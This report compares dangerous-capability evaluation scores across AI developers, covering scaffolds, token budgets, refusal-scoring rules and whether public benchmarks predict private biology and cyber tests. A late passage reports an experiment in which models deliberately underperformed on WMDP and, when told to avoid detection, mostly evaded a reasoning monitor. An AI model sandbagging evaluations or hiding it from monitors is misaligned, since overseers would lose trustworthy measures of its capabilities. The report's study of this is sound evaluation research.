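Differences are easiest to correct when the developer already has the necessary data. If a company publishes the result of every attempt at every task, an outsider can apply another company's scoring rule or remove tasks that only one company used. For example, if a model exploited a flaw in only one of its five attempts, three attempts chosen at random would include that success 60% of the time. Averaging such figures over all 41 flaws would convert full-exploit results from a five-attempt rule to a three-attempt rule. Anthropic could calculate a five-attempt score without running anything again, because it has already made five attempts.

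Rescoring a past test with a different grader requires the model's saved responses. OpenAI could apply its new SEC-bench Pro grader to Sol's old answers if it kept them and the record of how Sol produced them. Outsiders usually can't do this because developers publish scores and a few examples but rarely the complete responses.

When a test's items or software change, someone has to run the same models on both versions to make old and new scores comparable. This works well if every model's score changes by a similar amount, as seems to happen with strong models on the two versions of the virology test. When Anthropic changed its virology software, however, the two known score changes were −4 and +3 points, a standard deviation of about 5 points. Using their average to convert a third model's score would give a standard error of about 6 points, and even that is a rough estimate because it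 comes from only two models. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the old software in April, so its converted score would be about 57%, with a 95% range at least 12 points wide on either side. That range is too wide to show whether Mythos 5.1, which scored 58% on the new software, had improved.

A published conversion can't restore information that a test never collected. o3 and o1 got the same score on the single-answer virology test, and the difference between them appeared only when both were run on the harder form. That comparison is no longer possible if a developer withdraws a model before anyone has tested it on the newer version. Outsiders can't make it at all for a model that a developer uses only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

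## How elicitation and refusals change a score

Two developers can run the same test and get scores that aren't comparable, because each decides how to run it. Each developer chooses the model version, how much the model may reason, how many tokens it may use, and its tools and scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools over many steps). Each also chooses the number of attempts and how to score refusals. Experiments published in 2026 show that some of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between two leading models.

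### Scaffolds and tools

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on the same 139 questions. GAIA is a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and reading files. Each model had three attempts at each question, with its reasoning mode switched off.

The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between thinking and acting in a single loop. The second gives the same model three roles: a planner, an actor that uses the tools, and a rater that decides whether the answer is good enough. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out. The table shows accuracy on the 86 harder questions.

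| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan first, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Changing the scaffold raised Opus's score by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by at most 6. It also changed the order of the models. GPT-5.5 beat Gemini by 7 points with ReAct but trailed it by about 4 when both planned first, a gap small enough to be chance. But if OpenAI had published its model's ReAct score and Google its model's plan-first score, Gemini would have appeared to lead by almost 10 points.

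Some of the 28-point gain for Opus may come from the tools, because the models had a full web browser and no text editor with ReAct, but web search and an editor with the two planning scaffolds. Opus's score differed by only about 1 point between the two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools, while Gemini's differed by 11 and Haiku's by 26. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's models also cut short many of the Opus runs. The table leaves those runs out, and counting them as wrong would halve the gain to 14 points.

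On the harder questions, the most capable of the three Anthropic models had the largest gap, although Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. An outsider therefore can't assume that the problem will shrink as models improve.

Access to data and software can also change how models rank. In its private test on the assembly of viral shells, Anthropic gave each model five sets of resources. Mythos 5.1 scored highest among the models when they had neither a protein model nor training data, and when they had a general protein database. Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5.1 in the two conditions that included data on related viruses. An outsider who saw only one condition could reasonably rank either model above the other, depending on the condition.

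A developer may publish the score from the more favourable setup. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported 63%, or 99% with new software connecting the model to the environment.

Scaffolds don't always change average scores much. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored more than 60,000 responses from six models on benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These benchmarks measure a model's behaviour, not its dangerous capabilities. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the average score by less than a point.

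The third scaffold splits a question into parts and often drops the answer options. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points, but on the sycophancy benchmark Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points while Llama 4 gained 18.8. Correcting both scores by the average effect would account for less than half of Opus's drop and move Llama's score in the wrong direction.

### Token budgets and repeated attempts

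A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write during a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of this limit on three successive models from each of Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

The study used one scaffold throughout and ran each task ten times. A model could keep submitting answers until it ran out of tokens or began repeating itself. In half the runs, each submission returned feedback on whether the answer was right, while the rest returned only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

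| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
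| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because the budgets were already large, and the experiment less than doubled them. The HealthBench result is more surprising, because a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is the least certain, since it comes from only 12 problems.

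These gains may overstate what a user would get. The researchers gave credit if any of a model's submissions was right, even if the model couldn't tell which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they didn't. An attacker can often check whether software works by running it, but someone with ten suggestions for fixing a failed biology experiment may have to try them in a laboratory.

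None of the benchmarks covers virology. Like Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks a model for answers without having it work inside a simulated computer. But extra tokens affected scores on those two benchmarks very differently, so neither result can be used to correct a VCT score.

The evidence on hacking is more direct. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at that limit, so a low score on such tasks with a much smaller budget could simply mean that the model ran out of tokens.

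Giving two models the same token budget doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Newer models tended to solve harder tasks and make better use of large budgets. In a hypothetical example, an older and a newer model might each score 40% with 100,000 tokens, but 45% and 70% with 10 million. Testing both only at the lower budget would hide the newer model's advantage. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing scores over a wide range of budgets.

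The score also depends on how a tester divides the token budget. When the researchers split the same token total across ten attempts, the chance of at least one success rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Three of the six models did worse on FrontierMath, presumably because each attempt was too short.

Irregular's results, which OpenAI includes in its Astra card, report both average success and success in at least one attempt, and readers could easily confuse the two, as with ExploitBench. On a test of long hacking tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once and had an average success rate of 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six of ten at least once and had an average of 27%. Comparing the 60% of challenges that Sol solved at least once with Astra's 59% average would make the models look nearly equal.

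We can learn less from these experiments about reasoning effort, which sets how much a model thinks before it acts. Starace switched reasoning off, while McFadyen and colleagues kept it high and allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per step. They chose that limit because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there, so the highest setting may not always produce the best score.

### The dispute over Mythos 5.1's test budget

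Elicitation also affects scores on private tests. On the RNA test tied to CB-2, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens per attempt, while the human participants had two to three hours.

Outside reviewers of the system card argued that this budget may have been too small to show what the model could do. They estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, assuming $50 per million tokens and $150 to $250 an hour for a specialist. They asked Anthropic to raise the budget, publish scores at several budgets, or justify the current one.

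The comparison in dollars is the weaker part of the reviewers' case, because prices can change when a model's abilities don't. The model's successor costs $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A two-hour limit also makes sense if the aim is to compare the model with people who had about as long. But someone trying to develop a weapon wouldn't have to stop after two hours, so the reviewers are right that a safety assessment should also examine larger budgets.

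The card offers some evidence that Mythos 5.1 could have done better. In a second version of the test, Anthropic allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and supplied eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, but the reports may have contributed, so the result doesn't show how much the extra tokens helped.

A larger budget might have raised the model's average above the best human participant's score, which was Anthropic's higher pass mark. That alone probably wouldn't have changed the determination, because it rested mainly on expert red teaming. The reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 but thought the decision depended too heavily on the judgement of a few experts.

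The token budget matters for predicting a missing private score, even if the determination is right. If Anthropic gave its next model five million tokens on the same test, some of the improvement could come from the larger budget, and a prediction based on Mythos 5.1's result would then be too low.

### Released and helpful-only versions

If a model can solve a virology problem but refuses to answer, its score understates the help a person might get by bypassing its safeguards. Anthropic therefore took several of Mythos 5.1's scores, possibly including its 58% on the VCT, from an earlier helpful-only version. Red teaming and uplift trials were prone to the same problem as the automated tests.

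A helpful-only version can differ from the released model in more than its refusals. Anthropic's was an earlier snapshot that had missed some training, and it still occasionally refused or underperformed on dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic also suspects that poor scientific judgement, one of the weaknesses its red teamers found, was somewhat worse in this version than in the released model. The company says this modestly reduces its confidence in its assessment.

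OpenAI ran both helpful-only and released versions on its private biology tests, and neither kind was consistently better. Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 on the protein test, below the released model's 0.40, but it did better than the released model on the cell-entry test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.43 on the cell-entry test, slightly behind Astra's helpful-only version and slightly ahead of its released version.

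OpenAI uses the better of the two results on the protein test. This approach, like Anthropic's choice of the best snapshot for Opus 5, suits a safety assessment better than a comparison between developers.

Developers can also change how often a model refuses without changing the underlying model. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, an early variant without OpenAI's separate biology filters rarely refused tasks about evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Testing the second variant would show almost nothing about what the model could do without its safeguards, though it would show a lot about the safeguards themselves.

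### Three ways to count refusals

If a model refuses some questions, the tester has to decide how those refusals enter the score. Let *a* be the share of all questions it answers correctly and *f* the share it refuses. There are three common rules:

- **Count refusals as wrong:** the score is *a*.
- **Exclude refusals:** the score is *a* ÷ (1 − *f*).
- **Count refusals as right:** the score is *a* + *f*.

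Each rule makes a different assumption about how the model would have done on the questions it refused. The first assumes it would have got them all wrong, and the third assumes it would have got them all right. Excluding refusals assumes it would have done as well on those questions as on the rest. That could be too generous or too harsh, because models don't refuse at random, and the questions that sound most dangerous may also be unusually hard or easy.

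OpenAI publishes two scores for Astra on each of its four High-level biology tests, one counting refusals as wrong and the other counting them as right. If refusals earned no credit in the lower score, the difference between the two is the share of questions refused. Readers can use that share to calculate the score with refusals excluded.

| Test | Refused | Counted as wrong | Excluded | Counted as right | Indicative threshold |
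|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 7.33% | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 4.01% | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 26.67% | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 15.02% | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

On the VCT, Astra refused about 24 of the 322 questions. Excluding them raises its score from 55.78% to about 60.2% (55.78 ÷ 92.67). All three scores are far above OpenAI's threshold of 31%, so how refusals are counted doesn't affect whether Astra passes.

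How refusals are scored affects which company's model appears to lead. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, which is ahead of Astra if OpenAI counts refusals as wrong and behind it under either of the other rules. In SecureBio's own test, which excludes refusals, Astra scored 57.8%, almost level with Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic doesn't specify how it scored refusals on the VCT. If Mythos 5.1 refused some questions and Anthropic counted them as wrong, the model's score would also rise under the other rules. Twelve refusals would be enough to put it narrowly ahead of Astra again if refusals were excluded for both models.

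Suppose instead that the 58% came from a helpful-only version that answered everything. The fair comparison would then be with the score Astra would have got if it had answered the 24 questions it refused. It would have needed to get about 30% of them right to match the 58%. Since it got 60% of the others right, it might well have scored slightly higher. But a lead of 2 or 3 points would still be too small to rank the two models, even if Anthropic disclosed its rule.

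Whether Astra reaches the 80% threshold on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and 6 incorrectly, and refused 16. Counting refusals as wrong gives a score of 63.33% (38/60), excluding them gives about 86.4% (38/44), and counting them as right gives 90% (54/60).

To reach 80%, Astra would have needed 48 correct answers, including 10 on the 16 questions it refused. Random guessing among the four options would have produced about 4 on those 16. Getting 10 seems plausible given Astra's accuracy on the questions it answered, but the published score can't show whether it would have done so. A helpful-only version that answered all 60 questions could provide better evidence.

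These calculations all assume that refusals earned no credit in the lower score. OpenAI also counts as refusals some "safe completions", in which the model responds without fully answering. If some of these were marked correct, the true share of refusals would be higher. For example, suppose Astra had refused 10% of the VCT questions by this definition and received credit for 2.67% of them. The two published scores would be the same, but excluding refusals would give 53.11 ÷ 90, or 59.0%, instead of 60.2%.

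Developers can also misidentify refusals. OpenAI uses automated probes to find them. Gringras found that using keywords instead of an AI judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings in a study of safety benchmarks. Two developers could therefore use the same rule for refusals but disagree about which responses are refusals.

If refusals count as correct, a newer model can score higher than its predecessors simply because it refuses more often. OpenAI says Astra refused more often than its predecessors on some of these tests, and attributes most of the large jumps in the adjusted scores to safety training. A model that refused every question would score 100% under this rule, score 0% if refusals counted as wrong, and have no score if they were excluded.

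OpenAI's choice makes sense for deciding on safeguards, since it avoids treating a model as harmless just because it refuses. For comparing models, a developer would do better to publish the numbers of correct, incorrect and refused answers, so that readers could calculate all three scores.

### When a score is a lower bound

Poor prompts, missing tools, small token budgets, unsuitable scaffolds and refusals counted as wrong usually keep a score below a model's ability. A model may also underperform deliberately. In these cases, the score is a lower bound on ability, unless something else has inflated it. Luck, contamination, feedback on which attempts were right, refusals counted as right, or choosing the best of several versions could inflate a score.

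OpenAI calls the score with refusals counted as correct, 63.11%, "a conservative upper bound on performance". The bound holds only under that test's conditions, because Astra might correctly answer some of the questions it got wrong if it had more tokens or better tools.

If Astra's 55.78% and Mythos 5.1's 58% are both lower bounds, Astra might score 70% under better conditions and Mythos 5.1 65%, or the other way round. To show that one model is better, an outsider would need an upper limit on the other's ability that is below the first model's score. The nearest thing to an upper limit is a score that stops rising as the budget grows, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a different scaffold might still raise it.

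This also weakens the case for treating an undisclosed model like a known one that it outscores. Suppose the known model scored 50% on a public test, and its developer placed it over a capability threshold after much more thorough private testing. An undisclosed model that scores 60% has beaten that public result, but the known model might have scored 70% if its developer had run the public test as carefully as the private ones.

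The comparison is more convincing if both models took the public test under the same conditions and better elicitation would have raised their scores about equally. Outsiders can check the test conditions if developers publish their methods, but measuring the effect of better elicitation requires experiments on both models. In Starace's experiment, replacing ReAct with the three-role scaffold raised Opus 4.7's score by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by less than 2.

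## Whether public scores predict private ones

If two developers ran the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the same questions, tools and refusal rule, an outsider could compare their models' scores. The outsider could infer a missing private result from those scores only if models that did better on the VCT also did better on the private test, and if the same private score meant the same thing under both models' thresholds.

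No published study seems to have correlated a public benchmark with a private biology or cybersecurity evaluation. The available evidence is research on how well public benchmarks predict each other, plus scores from the few models whose system cards report both kinds.

### Why scores tend to rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of economic benchmarks for AI, cites an analysis of 591 models on twelve tests, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73. One explanation is that the tests all measure, in part, the same general ability. If private tests also measure it, a public score should help predict a private one. At a correlation of 0.73, the typical error of a linear prediction is about 32% smaller than that of guessing the average score for every model.

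Predictions based on several scores can be more accurate than those based on one. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered 23% of the possible combinations, and built a method to predict the rest. The method converts each percentage, s, to a logit, log(s ÷ (100 − s)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 100. It then combines the model's average, the benchmark's average and a correction from two underlying factors. When the researchers hid known scores and used the method to predict them, the median error was 4.6 points.

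In the completed table, the strongest factor orders models by general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The next factor separates benchmarks by subject, with long documents and coding towards one end and competition mathematics and web research towards the other.

Predicting a newly released model's scores is closer to what an outsider has to do. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this on 27 models. For each one, they fitted the method using only older models and gave it a few of the new model's scores.

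| Scores revealed | Median error in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 2.57 |

The improvement is partly automatic, because the researchers count each revealed score as a perfect prediction. If a model has 25 published scores and the method is given 10, 40% of the errors are zero by definition. The median error could then be 2.57 points even if only about a sixth of the real predictions were that accurate. This barely affects the figure for one revealed score, which is also the closest to the case of an outsider who has only a VCT score. The median error in that case would be about 9 points.

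Rankings are easier to predict than scores. With half of each model's scores hidden, the method ordered 84% of model pairs correctly, and 92% of pairs that were at least five points apart.

These results probably make prediction look easier than it would be for dangerous-capability tests. The 84 models range from small ones with a billion parameters to GPT-5.5, and almost any test separates those. Outsiders usually want to compare models near the frontier, whose scores vary much less. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.73 across all models, and public scores among frontier models have a quarter of the full standard deviation. If the relationship is linear with the same scatter throughout, the correlation among frontier models is about 0.26. Predicting from public scores would then reduce the typical error by about 3% compared with guessing the frontier average for every model.

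Subject matter also limits what a general factor can predict. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), six major benchmarks all correlate positively, but the correlation between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, is only 0.04. That figure is very uncertain, since some pairs of benchmarks have scores for as few as five models in common. With five models, a measured correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.87 to 0.89.

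*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a 95% prediction interval for each score it predicts, which is more useful than a single number. Most of the intervals are narrow, but those for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, are not. This is discouraging for predicting scores on the written biology tests, because GPQA resembles them more than most benchmarks do.

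Refusals may also make scores on two tests correlate less than the abilities behind them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares model rankings on 56 benchmarks and finds that they agree across tests of the same capability but not across tests of the same safety concept. The VCT measures a capability, but when refusals affect a score, that score also depends on safety behaviour.

### Biology scores from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

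OpenAI's system cards for Sol (July) and Astra (September) give each model's results on public and private tests. Astra's scores below count refusals as wrong where OpenAI reports scores both with and without that rule.

| Test | Access | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, run by OpenAI | Shared | 55.5% | 55.78% |
| VCT, run by SecureBio | Shared | 53.5% | 57.8% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Public questions, rewritten by OpenAI | 43.5% | 41.36% |
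| TroubleshootingBench | Private | 48.0% | 48.44% |
| Capsid packaging (rank correlation) | Private | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Protein function (R²) | Private | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus cell entry (composite score) | Private | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Protein binding | Private | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| DNA design (wins over a standard method) | Built on a published benchmark | 13.7% | 11.27% |

OpenAI reported little change between Sol and Astra in the VCT score or in three of the private scores. Someone who relied on the VCT would have predicted those three results correctly but missed the improvement on protein function, where Astra's predictions explained 40% of the variation in laboratory results and Sol's explained 30%. Part of that improvement may be due to OpenAI reporting the better of two versions of Astra.

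The 2.4-point fall on DNA design is probably noise. With 550 tasks and success rates near 12%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2 points.

The protein-binding test was a poor measure for several generations of models, so the apparent sharp decline in scores is unreliable. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 3.5%, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 0.0%, and then Sol scored 7.6%. Some models worked out in training that exactly one of the five candidate proteins in each task binds. A model that knew this and guessed at random in each of four attempts would be right at least once 59% of the time. OpenAI's threshold was 30%, so a model could have passed without knowing any more biology, which no public biology score would predict.

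Even the change in the public score is uncertain. OpenAI reported that Sol scored 55.5% on 350 virology questions, while Astra's score is based on 322, and the July card doesn't explain how refusals were scored on this test. OpenAI says that counting refusals as correct is consistent with its earlier cards. If Sol's score already counts them as correct, the comparable score for Astra is 63.11%, and the gain is 7.6 points instead of 0.3. Much of that larger gain could come from more refusals rather than greater knowledge of virology.

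SecureBio's figures suggest a gain of about 4 points, which is less than two standard errors for a test of this length. The figures may also not be for matching versions, since Sol's 53.5% is the best result from several configurations.

Results on SecureBio's other tests were mixed. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 61.6% on World-Class Bio, compared with Sol's 67.6%, but scored almost the same as Sol on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. On ReproBAIT, which asks agents to rebuild published biological AI models, the helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol on the same six tasks.

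Sol scored 85% on ReproBAIT in its July system card. Comparing that score with Astra's from the September card would show a small decline from Sol to Astra, whereas SecureBio's matched comparison shows a gain of 14 points. A dataset built from system cards should therefore use scores from one comparison wherever possible, even if that means replacing the number published at launch.

### Cybersecurity over the same two releases

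Astra's cybersecurity scores rose much more clearly. OpenAI's launch announcement gives results for both models on several of these tests, and Irregular ran others.

| Test | Access | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Public | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | Public | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | Public | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | Private to OpenAI | 5.5% | 39.0% |
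| Sandbox Bench | Private to OpenAI | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| FrontierCyber | Run by Irregular | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | Run by Irregular | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion | Run by Irregular | 51% | 52% |

These scores are the best evidence in the cards for the third premise. Every public score in the table rose, and so did four of the five private ones. An outsider who saw only the public results would have correctly expected a stronger model.

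The size of the change is harder to predict. On the logit scale, Astra gained about 0.5 on ExploitGym, but between 1.2 and 2.9 on the four private tests that improved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports almost no change on evasion. Predictions based on ExploitGym would have been too low for those four tests and too high for evasion.

These releases are also evidence against relying on a general ability factor alone. Readers could hardly have told from Astra's VCT score that its success rate on long hacking tasks had doubled. To predict a private score, a public test has to cover the same subject, and even then the private test may measure a skill, such as evasion, that improves at a different time from the skills the public test measures.

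Predicting private scores from public ones assumes that a model tries equally hard on every test. OpenAI instructed Astra and Sol to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When Astra was also told to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately failed. The experiment doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being asked. But if a model did so only on private tests, its public scores would no longer predict its private ones, and the developer might not notice.

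### ExploitBench and its private refresh

Public scores should predict private ones best when the private test closely copies the public one. In *GreekMMLU* (2026), a test of general knowledge in Greek, scores on the public and private parts correlate at about 0.99. Both parts belong to one benchmark, so the result mainly shows that a withheld part of a test can rank models much as the public part does. Predicting scores is harder when a test is rebuilt from new material.

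Astra scored 100% on the public ExploitBench and 39.0% on OpenAI's private version, which uses flaws from June to August 2026, too recent to be in Astra's training data. The tests differ in other ways too, so contamination may not account for the whole 61-point difference.

The private version has 20 flaws, about half as many as the public version, and tests whether a model can run its own code in both the JavaScript engine and official releases of Chrome. The public version gives partial credit and doesn't use a full production browser. OpenAI warns that some of the newer flaws may not allow code execution under the test's conditions, so a score of 100% may be impossible.

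On the public benchmark, OpenAI pools five attempts at each flaw, counting a success if any of them works, but it may not do so on the private one. Sol's private score of 5.5% equals 1.1 flaws out of 20, which isn't a whole number, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts or given partial credit. If it averaged attempts, and Astra had a 39% chance of success on every flaw, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 92% of the time. If Astra instead exploited the same flaws on every attempt, pooling would add nothing. Pooling could explain anywhere from none of the gap to most of it.

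Sol's results don't isolate the effect of contamination either. Its score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, a larger drop than Astra's, but OpenAI attributes the low score to a limit of 300 turns. With fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings. Astra's lead over Sol grew from 21.5 points on the old flaws to at least 27.5 on the new ones. It should have shrunk if Astra had gained much more than Sol from memorizing old flaws. This is weak evidence against such a difference, because Astra couldn't score above 100% on the public test and Sol may have memorized old flaws too.

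OpenAI could measure the effect if it scored both sets of flaws by the same rule, on equally protected targets. The older and newer flaws would also need to be similarly hard to exploit, because recently disclosed ones might be harder. For now, the refresh supports the ranking of the two models, but an outsider could not have worked out 39.0% from the public result.

### Why saturation removes the signal

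When several models score 100% on a public test, their scores can't predict any differences between them on a private one. If another company's model also scored 100% on ExploitBench, that result wouldn't indicate whether the model would score 39%, 20% or 60% on OpenAI's private version.

Predictions become more sensitive to small errors as scores approach a test's maximum. On the logit scale, going from 95% to 99% is the same distance as from 50% to about 84%, so a few faulty questions or lucky answers near the top can look like a large difference in ability. A score of exactly 100% has an infinite logit. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore lower such scores slightly before using them, and the prediction depends partly on how much they lower them.

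The next strong model will probably score close to 100% on a saturated test, so its score there is little help in predicting its other results. *One Capability or Many?* cites a review which found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be. The tests with public scores for the most models may therefore be the ones that no longer distinguish between them.

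Private tests can also stop distinguishing between models. OpenAI found that Sol scored below GPT-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench and suggested that saturation and noise might explain the result. If the differences between models on a private test are mostly noise, even a good public test can't predict them.

### How much data a prediction needs

In its simplest useful form, a prediction gives each developer its own starting point:

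private score = developer's offset + slope × public score + error

The offset allows for the possibility that one developer's models do consistently better on the private test than other models with the same public score, because of their training or test conditions. An analysis of Epoch AI's benchmark data, cited by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, gives some reason to expect such differences because it found a provider-specific pattern alongside general capability. But estimating a developer's offset requires scores on both tests for at least one of its models.

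This makes predictions within one company more realistic. An outsider can estimate the offset for an undisclosed OpenAI model from the known OpenAI models, but has to assume that both companies' models follow the same line when predicting an Anthropic model's score.

The prediction also needs an interval that allows for scatter among models and for uncertainty about the line. With one developer and normally distributed errors, the interval is:

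predicted score ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² ÷ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here n is the number of known models, s is the scatter around the line, x is the new model's public score, xᵢ are the known models' public scores, and x̄ is their average. The multiplier t comes from a standard table and is very large when n is small. The last term under the root widens the interval when the new model's public score is far from the others, as a new frontier model's often is.

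| Known models | 95% interval if the scatter is 4 points |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±59 points |
| 5 | ±14 points |
| 10 | ±10 points |
| 20 | ±9 points |

The table assumes that the new model's public score is exactly average, which gives the narrowest interval. With only two known models, the scatter can't be estimated, so there is no interval. Adding an offset for a second developer uses up one more observation, which raises the multiplier from about 3.2 to 4.3 when there are five models.

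Both cards give VCT scores for Sol and Astra in their text, so an outsider has two models from which to predict OpenAI's protein-function or cell-entry scores. The capsid test adds a third OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, if the outsider can find a comparable VCT score for it. The DNA-design test has up to five models, if the outsider can find comparable VCT scores for the others, but OpenAI has retired that test. TroubleshootingBench also has about five, counting Terra, Luna and GPT-5.5, but it may be saturated.

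Anthropic reports VCT scores from its updated software for Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. It also ran all three models on its private RNA and capsid tests, but it presents most of those scores only in charts. Its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also includes the VCT, but only adds an earlier measurement of Mythos 5.

The two companies' models can't be pooled because there is no private biology test with published scores for both under the same conditions. Each prediction is therefore based on two to five models from one company, some of them closely related. For comparison, Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores for at least eight models, and only models with at least 15 scores.

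Two models are too few to reliably predict protein-function scores from VCT scores. SecureBio later gave GPT-6.2 Astra about 61% on the VCT. A line through OpenAI's VCT scores for Sol and Astra rises by 0.10 in protein function for every 0.28 points on the VCT, so it predicts an R² of about 2.3 for the new model, although R² can't exceed 1. Using SecureBio's VCT scores for Sol and Astra instead gives a prediction of 0.47, below OpenAI's threshold of 0.60. This looks plausible, but with only two models there is no way to tell how wrong it might be.

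### The Dyno capsid test as an anchor

A private test that both companies ran could connect their other private results. The obvious candidate is the test on how viral shells (capsids) assemble, since Dyno Therapeutics supplies a version to each company.

The two versions currently measure different skills. OpenAI gives the model 5,000 examples, so a good data analyst could do well with only modest knowledge of capsids. Anthropic bases its pass mark on a condition with no examples, where the model must rely on what it already knows.

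The tools also differ. OpenAI provides web search and numerical descriptions of each sequence, generated by a protein model. Anthropic allows no internet access and supplies a protein model in only one of its five conditions.

OpenAI's version also changed between cards, from 1,000 test sequences with access to a graphics processor in July to 1,100 with an ordinary processor in September. In the September card, OpenAI repeats Sol's July score of 0.529 without saying whether it ran Sol again, so even the scores it compares for Sol and Astra may come from different versions.

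The difference in metrics would be the easiest to remove. No fixed formula converts OpenAI's rank correlation into Anthropic's AUROC. For example, if half the sequences work and a model ranks all of them above the failures but orders the sequences within each group at random, its AUROC is 1 but its rank correlation is only about 0.75. If the companies kept their models' predictions and Dyno has the detailed measurements, Dyno could score each set of predictions with both metrics without rerunning any model.

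Rescoring wouldn't correct for differences in the examples and tools. To do that, both companies would have to run several models on the same version, with the same resources and budget, and publish the scores. Dyno is well placed to organise this because it already grades the predictions that Anthropic's models submit.

A common version would also need to separate models better than OpenAI's does. GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra scored 0.528, 0.529 and 0.528, although Astra did noticeably better than Sol on protein function. A test can't serve as an anchor between other tests if every model gets the same score on it. Anthropic's version may be more useful, since its models' scores vary with the resources they receive. Either way, the test covers only one part of biological design, so it would be a poor link to the red-teaming exercises in which experts assessed Mythos 5.1's originality and strategic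 judgement.

### What a private score means for a threshold

Even a correct prediction of a private score would determine a model's status only if the developer used that test the same way for both models. OpenAI changed how it used several tests in the two months between Sol and Astra.

In July, OpenAI listed ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro as "informational" and attached no capability threshold to them. It instead tied the Critical level to VulnLMP, an internal evaluation in which a model searches widely used software for flaws, sometimes for days. By September, OpenAI had retired VulnLMP and was using the three public benchmarks as part of its evidence that Astra was Critical, so the same ExploitBench score would have carried more weight than in July.

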